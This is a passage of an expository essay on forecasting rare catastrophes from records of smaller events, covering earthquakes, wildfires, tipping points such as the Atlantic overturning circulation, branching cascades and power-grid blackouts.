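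Kagan and Jackson estimated an upper limit from the movement of the plates, which converge off the Tohoku coast by about 8 centimeters a year. Earthquakes must eventually release much of that movement. With a tail exponent below 1, the largest earthquakes account for most of it, so one can calculate how large they must be to match the total. For all the subduction zones they studied, where one plate slides beneath another, they put the bend in the size distribution between magnitude 9.0 and 9.7. They estimate that the Tohoku coast has a magnitude-9 earthquake every 300 to 400 years.

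This estimate appeared after the earthquake, which is a reason for some suspicion. However, Kagan had used the same method in 1997 to get 8.5 to 8.7 for subduction zones, and Bird and Kagan got about 9.6 in 2004. These estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the plates. Doubling a single input, such as the width of the zone that slips, changes the result by about 0.6.

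The estimated average return time of 382 years is also barely consistent with the historical record. If the last comparable earthquake was in 869, the gap was 1,142 years, and the estimate implies only a 5% chance of a gap at least that long. Other researchers' estimates range from 260 to 1,000 years.

Using parameters estimated before the Sumatra and Tohoku earthquakes, the line predicts 5.2 earthquakes of magnitude 9 per century in subduction zones worldwide. Five happened. Kagan and Jackson rightly call the near-perfect match a coincidence, because a count of five is compatible with any true rate between about two and twelve per century. Still, extrapolating over more than three units of magnitude gave roughly the right answer.

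Geller wanted Japan to discard its hazard map and the methods behind it because the deadliest earthquakes since 1979 had struck places the map rated as relatively safe. Stein and colleagues ask only that mapmakers state their uncertainties and test their maps against simple alternatives, such as a map that assigns the same hazard to a whole region. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, reply that the critics confuse records of where earthquakes occurred with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake.

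They are right that if the map gives many locations a low probability of strong shaking, a few of them will be shaken anyway. But the calculation only includes earthquakes that the forecasters consider possible, and they had left out one as large as Tohoku. Tohoku is good evidence against inferring a maximum size from a short record. It is much weaker evidence against hazard mapping in general, and hardly any against extrapolation, because the forecasters had stopped extrapolating at magnitude 8.

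### Four records of fires

In *Forest fires* (1998), Malamud, Morein and Turcotte proposed treating fires the way seismologists treat earthquakes. They used four records of burned area, which Sornette reproduces in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009).

| Place | Years | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| US Fish and Wildlife Service lands | 1986–1995 | 4,284 |
| Western United States | 1150–1960 | 120 |
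| Alaskan boreal forests | 1990–1991 | 164 |
| Australian Capital Territory | 1926–1991 | 298 |

Fire sizes in all four records roughly followed power laws, with tail exponents between 0.3 and 0.5. Malamud and colleagues concluded that the sizes of small and medium fires can be used to quantify the risk of large ones. They supported this with the forest-fire model, which also produces a power law, but its tail exponent in simulations is about 0.15, lower than in any of the four records.

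Of the fires that reach one hectare, about 6% should reach 10,000 hectares if the exponent is 0.3, but only 1% if it is 0.5. A forecaster therefore needs an exponent from the same kind of landscape. According to Scientific American, a later study led by Malamud of more than 88,000 US fires from 1970 to 2000 again found power laws, but the ratio of small fires to large ones fell from east to west.

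Ricotta, Arianoutsou and colleagues (2001), in *Self-organized criticality of wildfires ecologically revisited*, found less regularity in eight Mediterranean wildfire records. Fire sizes spanned up to five orders of magnitude, but a single power law covered only 1.5 to 3.5 of those orders, with breaks at both ends. Malamud had suggested that such breaks come from incomplete data and from firefighting. Ricotta and colleagues suspect that the main controls on fire spread change with size, from local fuel, moisture and terrain in small fires to wind in large ones. They concede that their records, some only 15 years long, may contain too few large fires to locate the upper break reliably.

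This disagreement affects whether small fires can be used to predict large ones. If the breaks come from poor data, better records will restore the straight line. But if wind becomes the main influence in large fires, small fires result from a partly different process, and recording more of them won't help predict large ones.

### Power law or log-normal?

Corral and González applied their tests to satellite records from two of the regions in an earlier study. In Angola, a power law with a density exponent of about 1.8 (a tail exponent of 0.8) fits fires above 60 hectares. They prefer a log-normal because it fits from 10 hectares upward and covers more than four times as many fires. They call it a truncated log-normal because they cut it off at the small end, but it has no upper limit.

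In Canada, a log-normal distribution fits the sizes of fires from 3.3 hectares up to the largest in the record, 67,000 hectares. A power law with a density exponent of about 1.15 also fits, but only between 1 and 12,000 hectares. Although that range contains 97% of the fires, a forecaster who extrapolated the power law beyond it would have overstated the number of very large fires at least eightfold. If the power law continued without limit, 24% of fires larger than one hectare would exceed 12,000 hectares, but at most 3% of all fires in the record did.

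Two regions are too few to show how wildfires behave everywhere, and the earlier study found that two of its eight regions fit neither distribution. Corral and González conclude that wildfires, unlike earthquakes, have no nearly universal exponent. Three of Malamud's original four records also contain fewer than 300 fires each, which makes a power law hard to reject even when it is wrong.

### Recent fire seasons

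The most direct test would be to fit a distribution to older fires and check whether recent extreme seasons are consistent with it. Recent studies have come close to this but haven't done it. *Natural Disaster In Canada (2024)* (2025) fitted a distribution to the largest wildfire losses in each of two periods and found that both the typical scale of large losses and the heaviness of the tail had increased. But it measured losses in dollars, which also rise when people build more expensive homes near forests.

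*Semi-parametric bulk and tail regression using spline-based neural networks* (2025) models burned area in the United States and finds that environmental conditions affect ordinary fires and the largest ones differently. This fits Ricotta's suspicion about wind better than the idea that a large fire is a small one that didn't stop. The two largest fires were far bigger than any in the data used to train the model. A heavy-tailed distribution allows for such fires, so they don't show that the distribution has changed. But treating the largest past fire as the maximum would have repeated the mistake made at Tohoku.

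Errors about large fires matter a great deal because the largest 10% of fires account for 72% of the burned area in *PyroStack* (2026), a dataset of US fires. The total burned area in the dataset varies greatly from year to year, with a peak in 2020.

There is also good reason to expect the distribution of fire sizes to change. The plates off Japan move at nearly the same speed from one century to the next, but the conditions that produce fires change. *FireGen* (2026) still describes fire sizes as heavy-tailed, but notes that a changing climate has lengthened fire seasons and that housing has spread further into wildland. A forecaster could use only recent fires, but would then have few large ones to work from.

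## Bifurcation thresholds and why event counts miss them

As conditions change, a forecaster can at least refit the curve to recent fires. But in other systems, the control parameter drifts for years with little visible effect until it reaches a bifurcation threshold, a value at which a stable state disappears or becomes unstable. The system then moves to a very different state.

In *Prediction*, Sornette and Osorio (2010) contrast the kind of feedback that keeps a sandpile near its critical point with the usual description of a bifurcation, in which something outside the system sets the control parameter. Farms can keep leaking fertilizer into a lake whatever state the lake is in, so nothing holds the lake near its threshold or brings it back.

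### The fold

The simplest way for a stable state to disappear is a fold, which mathematicians also call a saddle-node bifurcation. Its equation is

dx/dt = r + x²,

where x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and r is the control parameter. In a shallow lake, x could be the murkiness of the water, measured from some reference level, and r the supply of nutrients.

Suppose r is −1. At x = −1 the right-hand side is zero, so the lake stays as it is. If a storm stirs it up to −0.9, the right-hand side is −0.19 and the water clears again, which makes x = −1 a stable state. The right-hand side is also zero at x = 1, but at 1.1 it is +0.21, so the water gets murkier, and does so faster and faster. This makes x = 1 an unstable state and the point of no return. (A real lake would eventually settle at some high level of murkiness, which the equation leaves out.)

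For any negative r, the stable state is at −√|r| and the unstable one is at √|r|. They are at −0.5 and 0.5 when r is −0.25, and at −0.1 and 0.1 when r is −0.01. At r = 0 they meet and vanish. When r is above zero, the lake turns murky whatever state it starts in. The equation never produces a small collapse, because the lake either returns to its stable state or keeps moving away from it.

Real lakes also get random pushes from the weather. Let s be the strength of this noise, so that in one unit of time it would spread x out with a variance of s² if nothing pulled x back. A run of pushes in the same direction can carry the lake past the unstable state even while r is negative. To get there, the lake has to overcome the pull toward the stable state, which is |r| − x² at each point. Adding up that pull over the whole distance between the two states gives the height of the barrier:

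barrier = (4/3)|r|^(3/2).

If the barrier is high compared with s², the chance of a collapse per unit of time, or escape rate, is about

(√|r|/π) × exp(−2 × barrier/s²).

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses the reciprocal of the same formula, which gives the average time until a collapse.

The escape rate depends exponentially on the height of the barrier, so moderate changes in r change the rate enormously. With s² = 0.1, the escape rate is about 10^(−12) at r = −1. At r = −0.25, the barrier is an eighth as high and the escape rate is about 0.006, or one collapse per 180 units of time. That is about seven billion times the rate at r = −1, although the stable state still exists. The formula is only rough at r = −0.25 because the barrier is no longer much higher than s².

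### A record without a collapse

Now let r rise from −1 by 0.001 per unit of time, so that it reaches the threshold at time 1,000. The last three columns of the table describe the lake's ordinary fluctuations.

| Time | r | Escape rate | Recovery rate | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 10^(−12) | 2 | 0.025 | 0.14 |
| 250 | −0.75 | 0.000000008 | 1.7 | 0.029 | 0.18 |
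| 500 | −0.5 | 0.00002 | 1.4 | 0.035 | 0.24 |
| 750 | −0.25 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

At time 500, the chance that the lake has already collapsed is below 0.1%, so an observer has almost certainly seen no collapse. From this record, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.006 collapses per unit of time. The true rate reaches that limit around time 750 and keeps rising. By about time 800, the lake is more likely than not to have collapsed, although r is still below zero.

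A second lake has the same noise, but its r stays at −1. This lake is practically certain to go 500 units without a collapse, and the drifting lake is more than 99.9% likely to do the same, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. But the drifting lake will probably collapse within the next 300 units, while the second lake would last about a trillion on average. We can learn almost nothing about the coming risk from a long record without a collapse unless we know how r is moving.

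### Critical slowing down

Some small changes are still informative. The lake's murkiness fluctuates all the time, and the fluctuations change as r rises.

Near the stable state, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of 2√|r|, called the recovery rate. This rate falls to zero as r approaches the threshold, an effect called critical slowing down. Because disturbances last longer, they accumulate, and the variance of x, which is s²/(4√|r|), grows. Successive measurements also become more alike. The correlation between x now and x one time unit later, called the autocorrelation, is exp(−2√|r|). As r goes from −1 to −0.01, the recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.2, the variance rises tenfold, and the autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.82. Researchers look for such changes as early-warning signals.

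With s² = 0.1, though, the lake would almost never survive until r = −0.01, where the tenfold rise in variance would be visible. By r = −0.25 the variance has only doubled. The lake would be as safe from chance collapse at r = −0.01 as it was at r = −1 only if s² were a thousand times smaller.

Even a small rise in variance can be detectable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give a formula for how much data is needed to distinguish the new variance from the old. At r = −0.5, about 110 units of time would be enough for 95% confidence, if measurements are frequent and the original variance is well known. An observer could therefore notice the change at around time 550, some 250 units before the likely collapse. So the strong claim that small events reveal nothing is false for this lake. The count of collapses stays at zero throughout this period, but counting large fluctuations would help. By a rough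 calculation, the lake spends 16 times as much of its time at least 0.5 away from its stable state when r is −0.25 as when r is −1.

Some systems give a more direct warning. If the state beyond the threshold already exists, noise can push the system into it and back several times before it stays there, which researchers call flickering. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes lake sediments showing that the water alternated between clear and turbid for years before it became turbid for good. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports flickering at the end of two wet periods, about 379,000 and 6,000 years ago, with extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years that began more than a thousand years before each transition. Flickers are the most useful kind of small event because each one briefly puts the system in the state that people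 are worried about.

The lake in the example is close to ideal for forecasts from critical slowing down. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) list what such forecasts assume. The system must pass slowly through a bifurcation, with weak and simple noise, and forecasters need enough good data to estimate the recovery rate. The system must also be close enough to the threshold for an equation like the fold to describe it, and the control parameter must keep moving in the same direction. They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a real system meets these conditions.

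### Drift, noise and speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip, or shift abruptly. A control parameter can drift across a bifurcation threshold, noise can push the system out of a state that is still stable, or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. A single system can combine them, as the drifting lake does when noise tips it at time 800.

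No trend precedes a collapse caused by noise alone. If r stays at −0.4, the lake collapses about once every 4,000 units of time, but its variance and autocorrelation are the same just before a typical collapse as long before it. Someone who knew the equation and the strength of the noise could still work out the risk from the size of the fluctuations. Without that knowledge, they couldn't tell from a steady variance whether the lake was safe or fragile.

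Collapses that happen by chance can also make warning signals look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. They kept every condition constant, so no threshold was approaching, and 266 of 1,000 populations collapsed by chance. In the data just before those collapses, they often found rising variance and autocorrelation, more often than in identical populations that survived. A population that collapses by chance must shrink over a quick run of steps, which in a short stretch of data resembles critical slowing down.

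Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still likely to recover at the time of the supposed warning. Anyone who tests warning signals only on famous historical collapses selects cases in the same way and risks the same mistake. Repeated experiments avoid this mistake because they include the systems that did not collapse.

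Change that is too fast can tip a system without crossing any bifurcation threshold. Ashwin and colleagues illustrate this with

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

where μ is a positive constant and λ rises at a speed v. The stable and unstable states are always 2√μ apart, so the barrier between them never shrinks. If someone froze λ at any moment, the system would settle safely. But both states keep moving, and the system lags behind the stable one. If v is greater than μ, the unstable state overtakes it and the system runs away.

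In a frame that moves with the two states, this is an ordinary fold with r = v − μ. If v rises slowly toward μ, disturbances therefore take longer to fade, as they did in the lake, but if v suddenly jumps past μ, the earlier record contains no warning. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) leaves open whether most tipping in nature is of this kind.

A rapid change in the control parameter also weakens the warning before an ordinary fold. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated 10,000 copies of a fold whose control parameter went from −1 to 1 in 15 units of time. The autocorrelation across the copies approached 1 only long after the parameter had crossed zero. Estimates from a single record, the only kind available for a real system, rose much less. A late signal can still be useful, since a system that has crossed a threshold may recover if the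 parameter goes back soon enough. Du Plessis and colleagues call this a safe overshoot.

Of the three kinds, slow drift gives the most reliable warning, noise gives no trend, and fast change may give its warning too late or give none. Thresholds for cascades in networks such as power grids are different, because small failures there grow as the threshold approaches.

### Tests on lakes and other records

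The best evidence for early-warning signals comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately push a system toward its threshold. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake until its food web shifted. As the theory predicts, variance and autocorrelation rose as the lake neared the critical point. However, the researchers knew which lake to watch and which way they were pushing it.

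In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings asked how often the signals would be right without such knowledge. They used records from a simulated population heading for collapse, a laboratory population of water fleas that other researchers had driven toward a crash, and an Antarctic ice core covering the period before a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, and simulated 500 new records from each model. They then compared two ways of telling the simulated records apart, which were testing for a rising trend in the variance and calculating which of the two models made the record more probable.

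| Record | Measurements | Collapses detected with 5% false alarms: rising variance | Collapses detected with 5% false alarms: model comparison | False alarms when detecting 90% of collapses: rising variance | False alarms when detecting 90% of collapses: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
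| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance detected about 5% of collapses at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is about as good as guessing. It did this poorly even though the test favored it, since every simulated collapse really was a fold. Comparing models did much better in most cases, but the simulated records came from the same two models it was choosing between. Its perfect score on the ice core is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on systems that follow neither model.

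Boettiger and Hastings also object to routinely fixing the false alarm rate at 5%, which implies that missing a catastrophe is better than raising a false alarm. Du Plessis and colleagues likewise want the cutoff to depend on what people would do with the warning and on the consequences of each error. For example, people don't need to wait for a warning to take a precaution that has no downside.

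Monitoring data from real lakes are even less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, collected plankton records from nine lakes, some going back to the 1960s and 1970s. They first checked two plankton communities in each lake for abrupt changes that looked like folds, and found them in only four of the 18. The others had changed in some other way or not abruptly. This gave 44 individual records that led up to a fold-like transition and 242 that did not.

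The most common approach tracks one kind of plankton at a time in a moving window of fixed length. On yearly data it classified only 29% of cases correctly, which is worse than chance. The best method combined many kinds of plankton and used a window that grew as data came in. It was right 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, but even the yearly result could be luck, because its 95% interval runs from 47% to 87%. A machine-learning model detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly identified only 20% of the records without one. On rescaled data, it detected only 12% of transitions but correctly identified 77% of the records without one.

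These figures probably overstate how well the signals work, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the data processing that worked best on the lakes with transitions. But the records were short, with only 9 to 30 years (median 17) left after the researchers removed everything from the transition onward. They also call their classification of the lakes a best guess, and a misclassified lake would make a good signal look bad. The results are therefore weak evidence against critical slowing down as a theory but good evidence against relying on it with the data that lake managers usually have. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review of climate tipping, reports the same shortage of long, unbroken, detailed climate records, especially for the oceans.

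### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Its collapse would make northern Europe much colder. Many researchers suspect that the AMOC has a fold because a weaker circulation brings less salt north. The northern water is then lighter and sinks less readily, which weakens the circulation further.

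Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen tried to estimate when the AMOC would reach the threshold. Continuous measurements began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020, minus twice the global average warming, as a stand-in for its strength. The variance and autocorrelation of this series rose above their normal range in about 1970 and stayed there. They fitted a model of a noisy fold bifurcation whose control parameter drifts toward zero at a constant rate. Their estimate of the most likely date for the threshold was 2057, with a 95% interval from 2034 to 2128 in their preprint. Later accounts, such as *InternAgent-1.5* (2026), give the interval as 2025 to 2095.

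The lake example shows how to estimate the date of a threshold from slowing recovery. The square of the recovery rate is 4|r|, which falls in a straight line if r rises steadily. It is 4 at time 0 and 2 at time 500, so the line reaches zero at time 1,000. That is the correct date for the threshold, but the lake will probably have collapsed by time 800. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's fitted values imply a similar problem for the AMOC. With a 50-year window, a rise in variance becomes detectable about 47 years before the threshold. From about 16 years before the threshold, the average wait for a collapse caused by noise is shorter than the 50-year window. That leaves about 30 years in which the signal is useful.

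A collapse can also come long after the threshold is crossed. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which the lag was as long as 1,300 years, and places low confidence in any date. It also reports the objection that slowly varying noise can produce the same signals with no bifurcation nearby. The title of a paper by Ben-Yami and colleagues, listed in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (2026), calls the uncertainties "too large to predict tipping times" from historical data.

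The estimated date depends heavily on the choice of measurements. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, built a simple model with two northern regions where water sinks, one of which can shut down before the other. Different quantities in the model gave different trends, because each follows the fold equation only very close to a threshold. A real warning signal could therefore precede a partial collapse without indicating when, or whether, a full one would follow. Lohmann also notes that several detailed models show no warning signal in the strength of the AMOC before it collapses, and that variability in ocean observations has risen in some places and fallen in others nearby.

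Du Plessis and colleagues describe other ways the straight line can mislead. The control parameter may speed up or reverse, or a different part of the system may become the slowest to recover, which changes the trend abruptly. They argue that a forecast should say whether tipping will happen within a stated period, because nobody can test a prediction without a deadline. But Lohmann points out that researchers can check methods for predicting earthquakes against previous earthquakes, whereas no one has observed a climate system tip because of human emissions. Researchers also have no past crossings of the thresholds proposed for AI to check their methods against.

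Recent papers disagree even about whether the AMOC is changing, as is clear from the titles *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026). Both conclusions could be true, because a circulation could become less stable before it weakens noticeably. But in a fold, the stable state moves as the system nears the threshold, so a complete absence of weakening would be evidence against a nearby threshold.

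The AMOC might also tip because of the speed of warming. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) estimates that at projected rates of warming the AMOC would start to collapse at about 2.5°C, which the world could reach around 2060. An earlier estimate with no time limit was 4°C. The 2060 date is close to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's estimate of 2057 but hardly confirms it, because they assumed that the circulation keeps up with slowly changing conditions and the newer estimate assumes that it does not.

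Critical slowing down is therefore some evidence that the AMOC is losing stability, and Lohmann would still use it alongside other evidence, but it does not justify predicting the year in which the AMOC will collapse.

A different kind of warning comes from how the collapse unfolds in climate models. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, report that the deep part of the circulation shut down in every model run to 2300 under the highest emissions, and in at least one model under every emissions scenario. They worry that the models may be too unstable, partly because direct measurements from 2005 to 2023 show no significant trend. In these models, the deep mixing of northern waters always fails first, within 20 to 30 years, and the circulation shuts down about 50 years after the mixing stops. If the models have the order right, measurements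 of the mixing could give decades of notice without the need to extrapolate a trend in variance. That might still be too late to prevent the shutdown, because its cause would already be under way.

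## Cascades below and above a threshold, and the case of power grids

The sandpile has avalanches of every size, while the lake near its fold has no small collapses. A simple model of cascading failure can behave either way, depending on a single number.

### The branching process

Suppose one component of a system fails and directly causes a random number of others to fail. Each of those may cause more failures. If every failure acts independently and directly causes λ others on average, the cascade is a branching process, and λ is its branching ratio.

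When λ is below one, the average size of a cascade is easy to work out. The first failure causes λ others on average, those cause λ² more, and so on, which gives a total of

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ).

The average is 2 failures at λ = 0.5 and 10 at λ = 0.9. When λ is above one, the sum grows without limit. Roch gives the general theorem in *Modern Discrete Probability*. Cascades always die out when λ is below one (the subcritical case) and have a positive chance of continuing forever when it is above one (the supercritical case). Real systems have a limited number of components, so a cascade that would continue forever in the model runs through the whole system instead.

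The full distribution of sizes depends on how the number of direct consequences varies. A common choice is the Poisson distribution, which applies when each failure has a small chance of bringing down each of many other components. The chance that a cascade has exactly n failures is then

P(n) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^(n−1) / n!.

At λ = 1, the probability of a cascade of n failures is close to 0.4 × n^(−1.5) for large n, a power law with a density exponent of 1.5 and a tail exponent of 0.5. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, note that a very general class of branching processes has the same exponent at λ = 1. When λ is below 1, the power law holds only up to about 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ) failures, and larger cascades become exponentially rarer. The cutoff is about 190 failures at λ = 0.9 and about 20,000 at λ = 0.99.

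| λ | Average size | Median size | Chance of 1,000 failures or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 | 1 in 40 |

The typical cascade hardly changes as λ rises from 0.9 to 1. Half of all cascades still have no more than two failures, but the chance of a thousand or more failures rises about 2,500-fold. Counting cascades would not reveal this change, but recording their sizes would, because the average size grows tenfold between λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.99.

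The best estimate of λ is one minus the reciprocal of the average cascade size, and its standard error is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) for n cascades. With a hundred cascades at λ = 0.9, the standard error would be about 0.03. So small failures can be used to detect that this threshold is near, as long as the system is still below it.

### Cascades that happened to stop

Now suppose λ is 1.1, and let s be the chance that a cascade runs away. It does so if at least one of the first failure's direct consequences starts a runaway cascade of its own. The number of such consequences has a Poisson distribution with average λs, so the chance that there are none is e^(−λs), and therefore

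s = 1 − e^(−λs).

For λ = 1.1, the solution is s = 0.176, so more than four in five cascades stop by themselves. An observer may see several of these before one runs away.

To see what the ones that stop look like, rewrite the formula for their sizes as

P(n) = (1/λ) × (λe^(−λ))^n × n^(n−1)/n!.

Apart from the constant factor 1/λ, the probability of each cascade size depends on the branching ratio only through λe^(−λ). This quantity rises until λ = 1 and then falls, so each λ above one is paired with a value below one that gives the same result. For 1.1, that value is 0.906. Each size is 0.824 times as likely at 1.1 as at 0.906, and 0.824 is also the probability that a cascade at 1.1 stops. The cascades that stop when λ = 1.1 therefore have the same size distribution as all cascades when λ = 0.906, with an average of 10.7 failures.

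Mathematicians call this relationship duality, and it holds beyond the Poisson distribution. Gwynne and Liu (2024), in *Inverting the operation of conditioning a branching process on extinction*, describe as well known the fact that a supercritical process becomes subcritical when only the cases that die out are considered. Jagers and Lagerås (2008), in *General branching processes conditioned on extinction are still branching processes*, extended the result to a broader class of processes.

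So the sizes of stopped cascades can't show which twin produced them, no matter how many there are. The estimate of λ given above can't either, because it always comes out below one when computed from stopped cascades, whatever the true λ is. Every failure in such a cascade except the first was directly caused by an earlier one, so there are always fewer caused failures than failures.

The only evidence that distinguishes the twins is that every cascade stopped. All twenty cascades were certain to stop at λ = 0.906, but the probability that all twenty would stop at λ = 1.1 was 0.824^20, or about 2%. The likelihood ratio of about 48 to 1 strongly favors 0.906.

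Closer to the threshold, the same record is very weak evidence. At λ = 1.01, only 2% of cascades run away, so there is a 67% chance that twenty in a row would all stop. The ratio in favor of the twin, λ = 0.990, is only 1.5 to 1. Reaching 48 to 1 would take about 190 stopped cascades.

| λ | Chance of running away | Twin below one | Average size of cascades that stop | Odds for the twin after 20 stopped cascades |
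|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2.0% | 0.990 | 101 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 17.6% | 0.906 | 10.7 | 48 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 0.824 | 5.7 | 1,900 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 0.626 | 2.7 | 39 million to 1 |

The further λ is above one, the smaller the cascades that stop on their own tend to be. Small cascades are therefore reassuring only because a system far above the threshold would almost certainly have had a runaway cascade by now. The sizes of the cascades that stopped indicate how close λ is to one, and their number is evidence of which side it is on. If they average a hundred failures, for example, λ is close to one, but twenty cascades are too few to show whether it is above or below.

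After a record in which every cascade stopped, the remaining risk can even be higher when the suspected system is the less dangerous one. Suppose someone starts with even odds between λ = 1.1 and its twin. After twenty stopped cascades, they should give λ = 1.1 a probability of 2%, and the chance that the next cascade runs away is about 0.4%. If they start with even odds between λ = 1.01 and its twin, they should still give λ = 1.01 a probability of 40% after the same record, and the chance that the next cascade runs away is about 0.8%.

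As with the drifting lake, this works only while conditions stay the same. If twenty cascades stop while λ is 0.9, that is no evidence about what happens once λ reaches 1.1.

### Load as the control parameter

In a power grid, the most obvious control parameter is load. When a transmission line fails, the power it carried shifts to other lines, and heavily loaded lines have less spare capacity to carry it.

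Dobson and colleagues describe the CASCADE model, which reduces a grid to this one feature. The model has 1,000 identical components, each starting with a random load between some minimum and 1. A component fails if its load exceeds 1. A disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and each failure adds another 0.0004 to all the others.

Raising the minimum load raises the average and puts more components close to their limit. At an average load of 0.6, the loads are spread between 0.2 and 1, and an extra 0.0004 pushes 0.5 components over the limit on average, so λ is 0.5. At an average of 0.8, the loads are spread between 0.6 and 1, and λ is 1. λ reaches 2 at an average of 0.9.

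| Average load | λ | Chance that a disturbance causes no failures | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Large cascades are exponentially rare |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Sizes follow a power law over some range, with a density exponent of about 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | All 1,000 components fail 80% of the time |

At a load of 0.9, either a few components fail or all of them do, because once an intermediate number have failed, the rest always follow. The equation for s gives the same 80% at λ = 2.

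The twin of 2 is 0.406, so duality also implies that the disturbances that stop are mild. In the branching approximation, they cause 0.7 failures on average at a load of 0.9, compared with 1.0 at a load of 0.6. Small failures therefore look least worrying at the load where total failure is most likely, although a grid at that load would not go long without a total failure.

Models with more realistic physics also have critical loads, sometimes more than one. Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2002) simulated a 382-node network under rising demand in *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model*. Once demand exceeded what the generators could produce, the network gradually cut off customers. At 1.45 times that level, some lines reached their own limits and failed, and the losses became large and erratic. Between these two points, the total power delivered stayed constant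 while the load on some lines kept rising, so an observer watching only the total would have missed the approach to the second point. Power-law tails like those in real blackout data appeared only near the critical points.

### Blackout records

Dobson and colleagues collected estimates of how blackout sizes are distributed in several countries. The exponents in their sources are density exponents, and the last column converts them to tail exponents.

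| Place | Measure of size | Density exponent | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | various | 1.3 to 2.0 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| North America | power | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Sweden | energy | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Norway | power | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| New Zealand | energy | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| China | energy | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| China | power | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With a tail exponent of 0.6, blackouts ten times as large are only about four times rarer. The rare large ones therefore account for most of the energy that customers go without. Dobson and colleagues conclude that the total risk from large blackouts is comparable to or greater than the risk from small ones. Under the assumption that failures are independent, the risk from large blackouts would appear negligible.

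These exponents are close to 1.5, the value for a branching process at λ = 1, and Dobson and colleagues take this as a sign that grids operate near a critical point. But this power law, like others, has competing explanations. *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, which derived a power law from well-placed firebreaks, also inspired a model of blackouts, but the model had to allow for misplaced resources to fit the North American data well.

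In *Scale-free cascading failures*, Janicka, Sloothaak and Vlasiou (2024) attribute the power law in blackout sizes to the sizes of cities. In their model, the demand at each point of the network follows a power law, as city populations do. They prove that if a cascade splits the network, the power lost has the same tail exponent as the demand. Most large blackouts would then happen when a very large city is cut off. Small blackouts would still help forecasters estimate how often large ones occur, but a list of city sizes could work as well. They also write that there is too little statistical evidence that real grids organize themselves to a critical point.

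Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, agree that nobody has fully explained the power laws. They analyzed failures of single generators, lines and transformers. The timing of the failures is mostly random noise, with traces of self-organized criticality over longer periods. Repair times look more like the result of optimized planning.

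Pooling different kinds of failure can also mislead a forecaster. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, studied a local grid in the northeastern United States that had 558 events with at least ten line outages in six years. The tail exponent for the number of outages was 1.3 overall, but 0.5 for events caused by weather, 1.0 for those caused by trees and 2.5 for all others. If these exponents hold for larger events, a weather event with at least ten outages has about a 10% chance of reaching 1,000, compared with about 1 in 100,000 for an event in the "other" group. That group makes up almost half the record but contains practically no information about the largest events. The weather exponent matters most for forecasting those events, and it comes from only 29 events.

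### What could hold a grid near its critical point

Dobson and colleagues put demand growth at about 2% a year. If nobody upgraded the grid in the CASCADE model, this growth would raise the average load from 0.6 to the critical 0.8 in about 15 years, and to 0.9 in another six. Demand on real grids has grown for many decades, yet most disturbances don't cause total blackouts, so something must counteract the rise in load.

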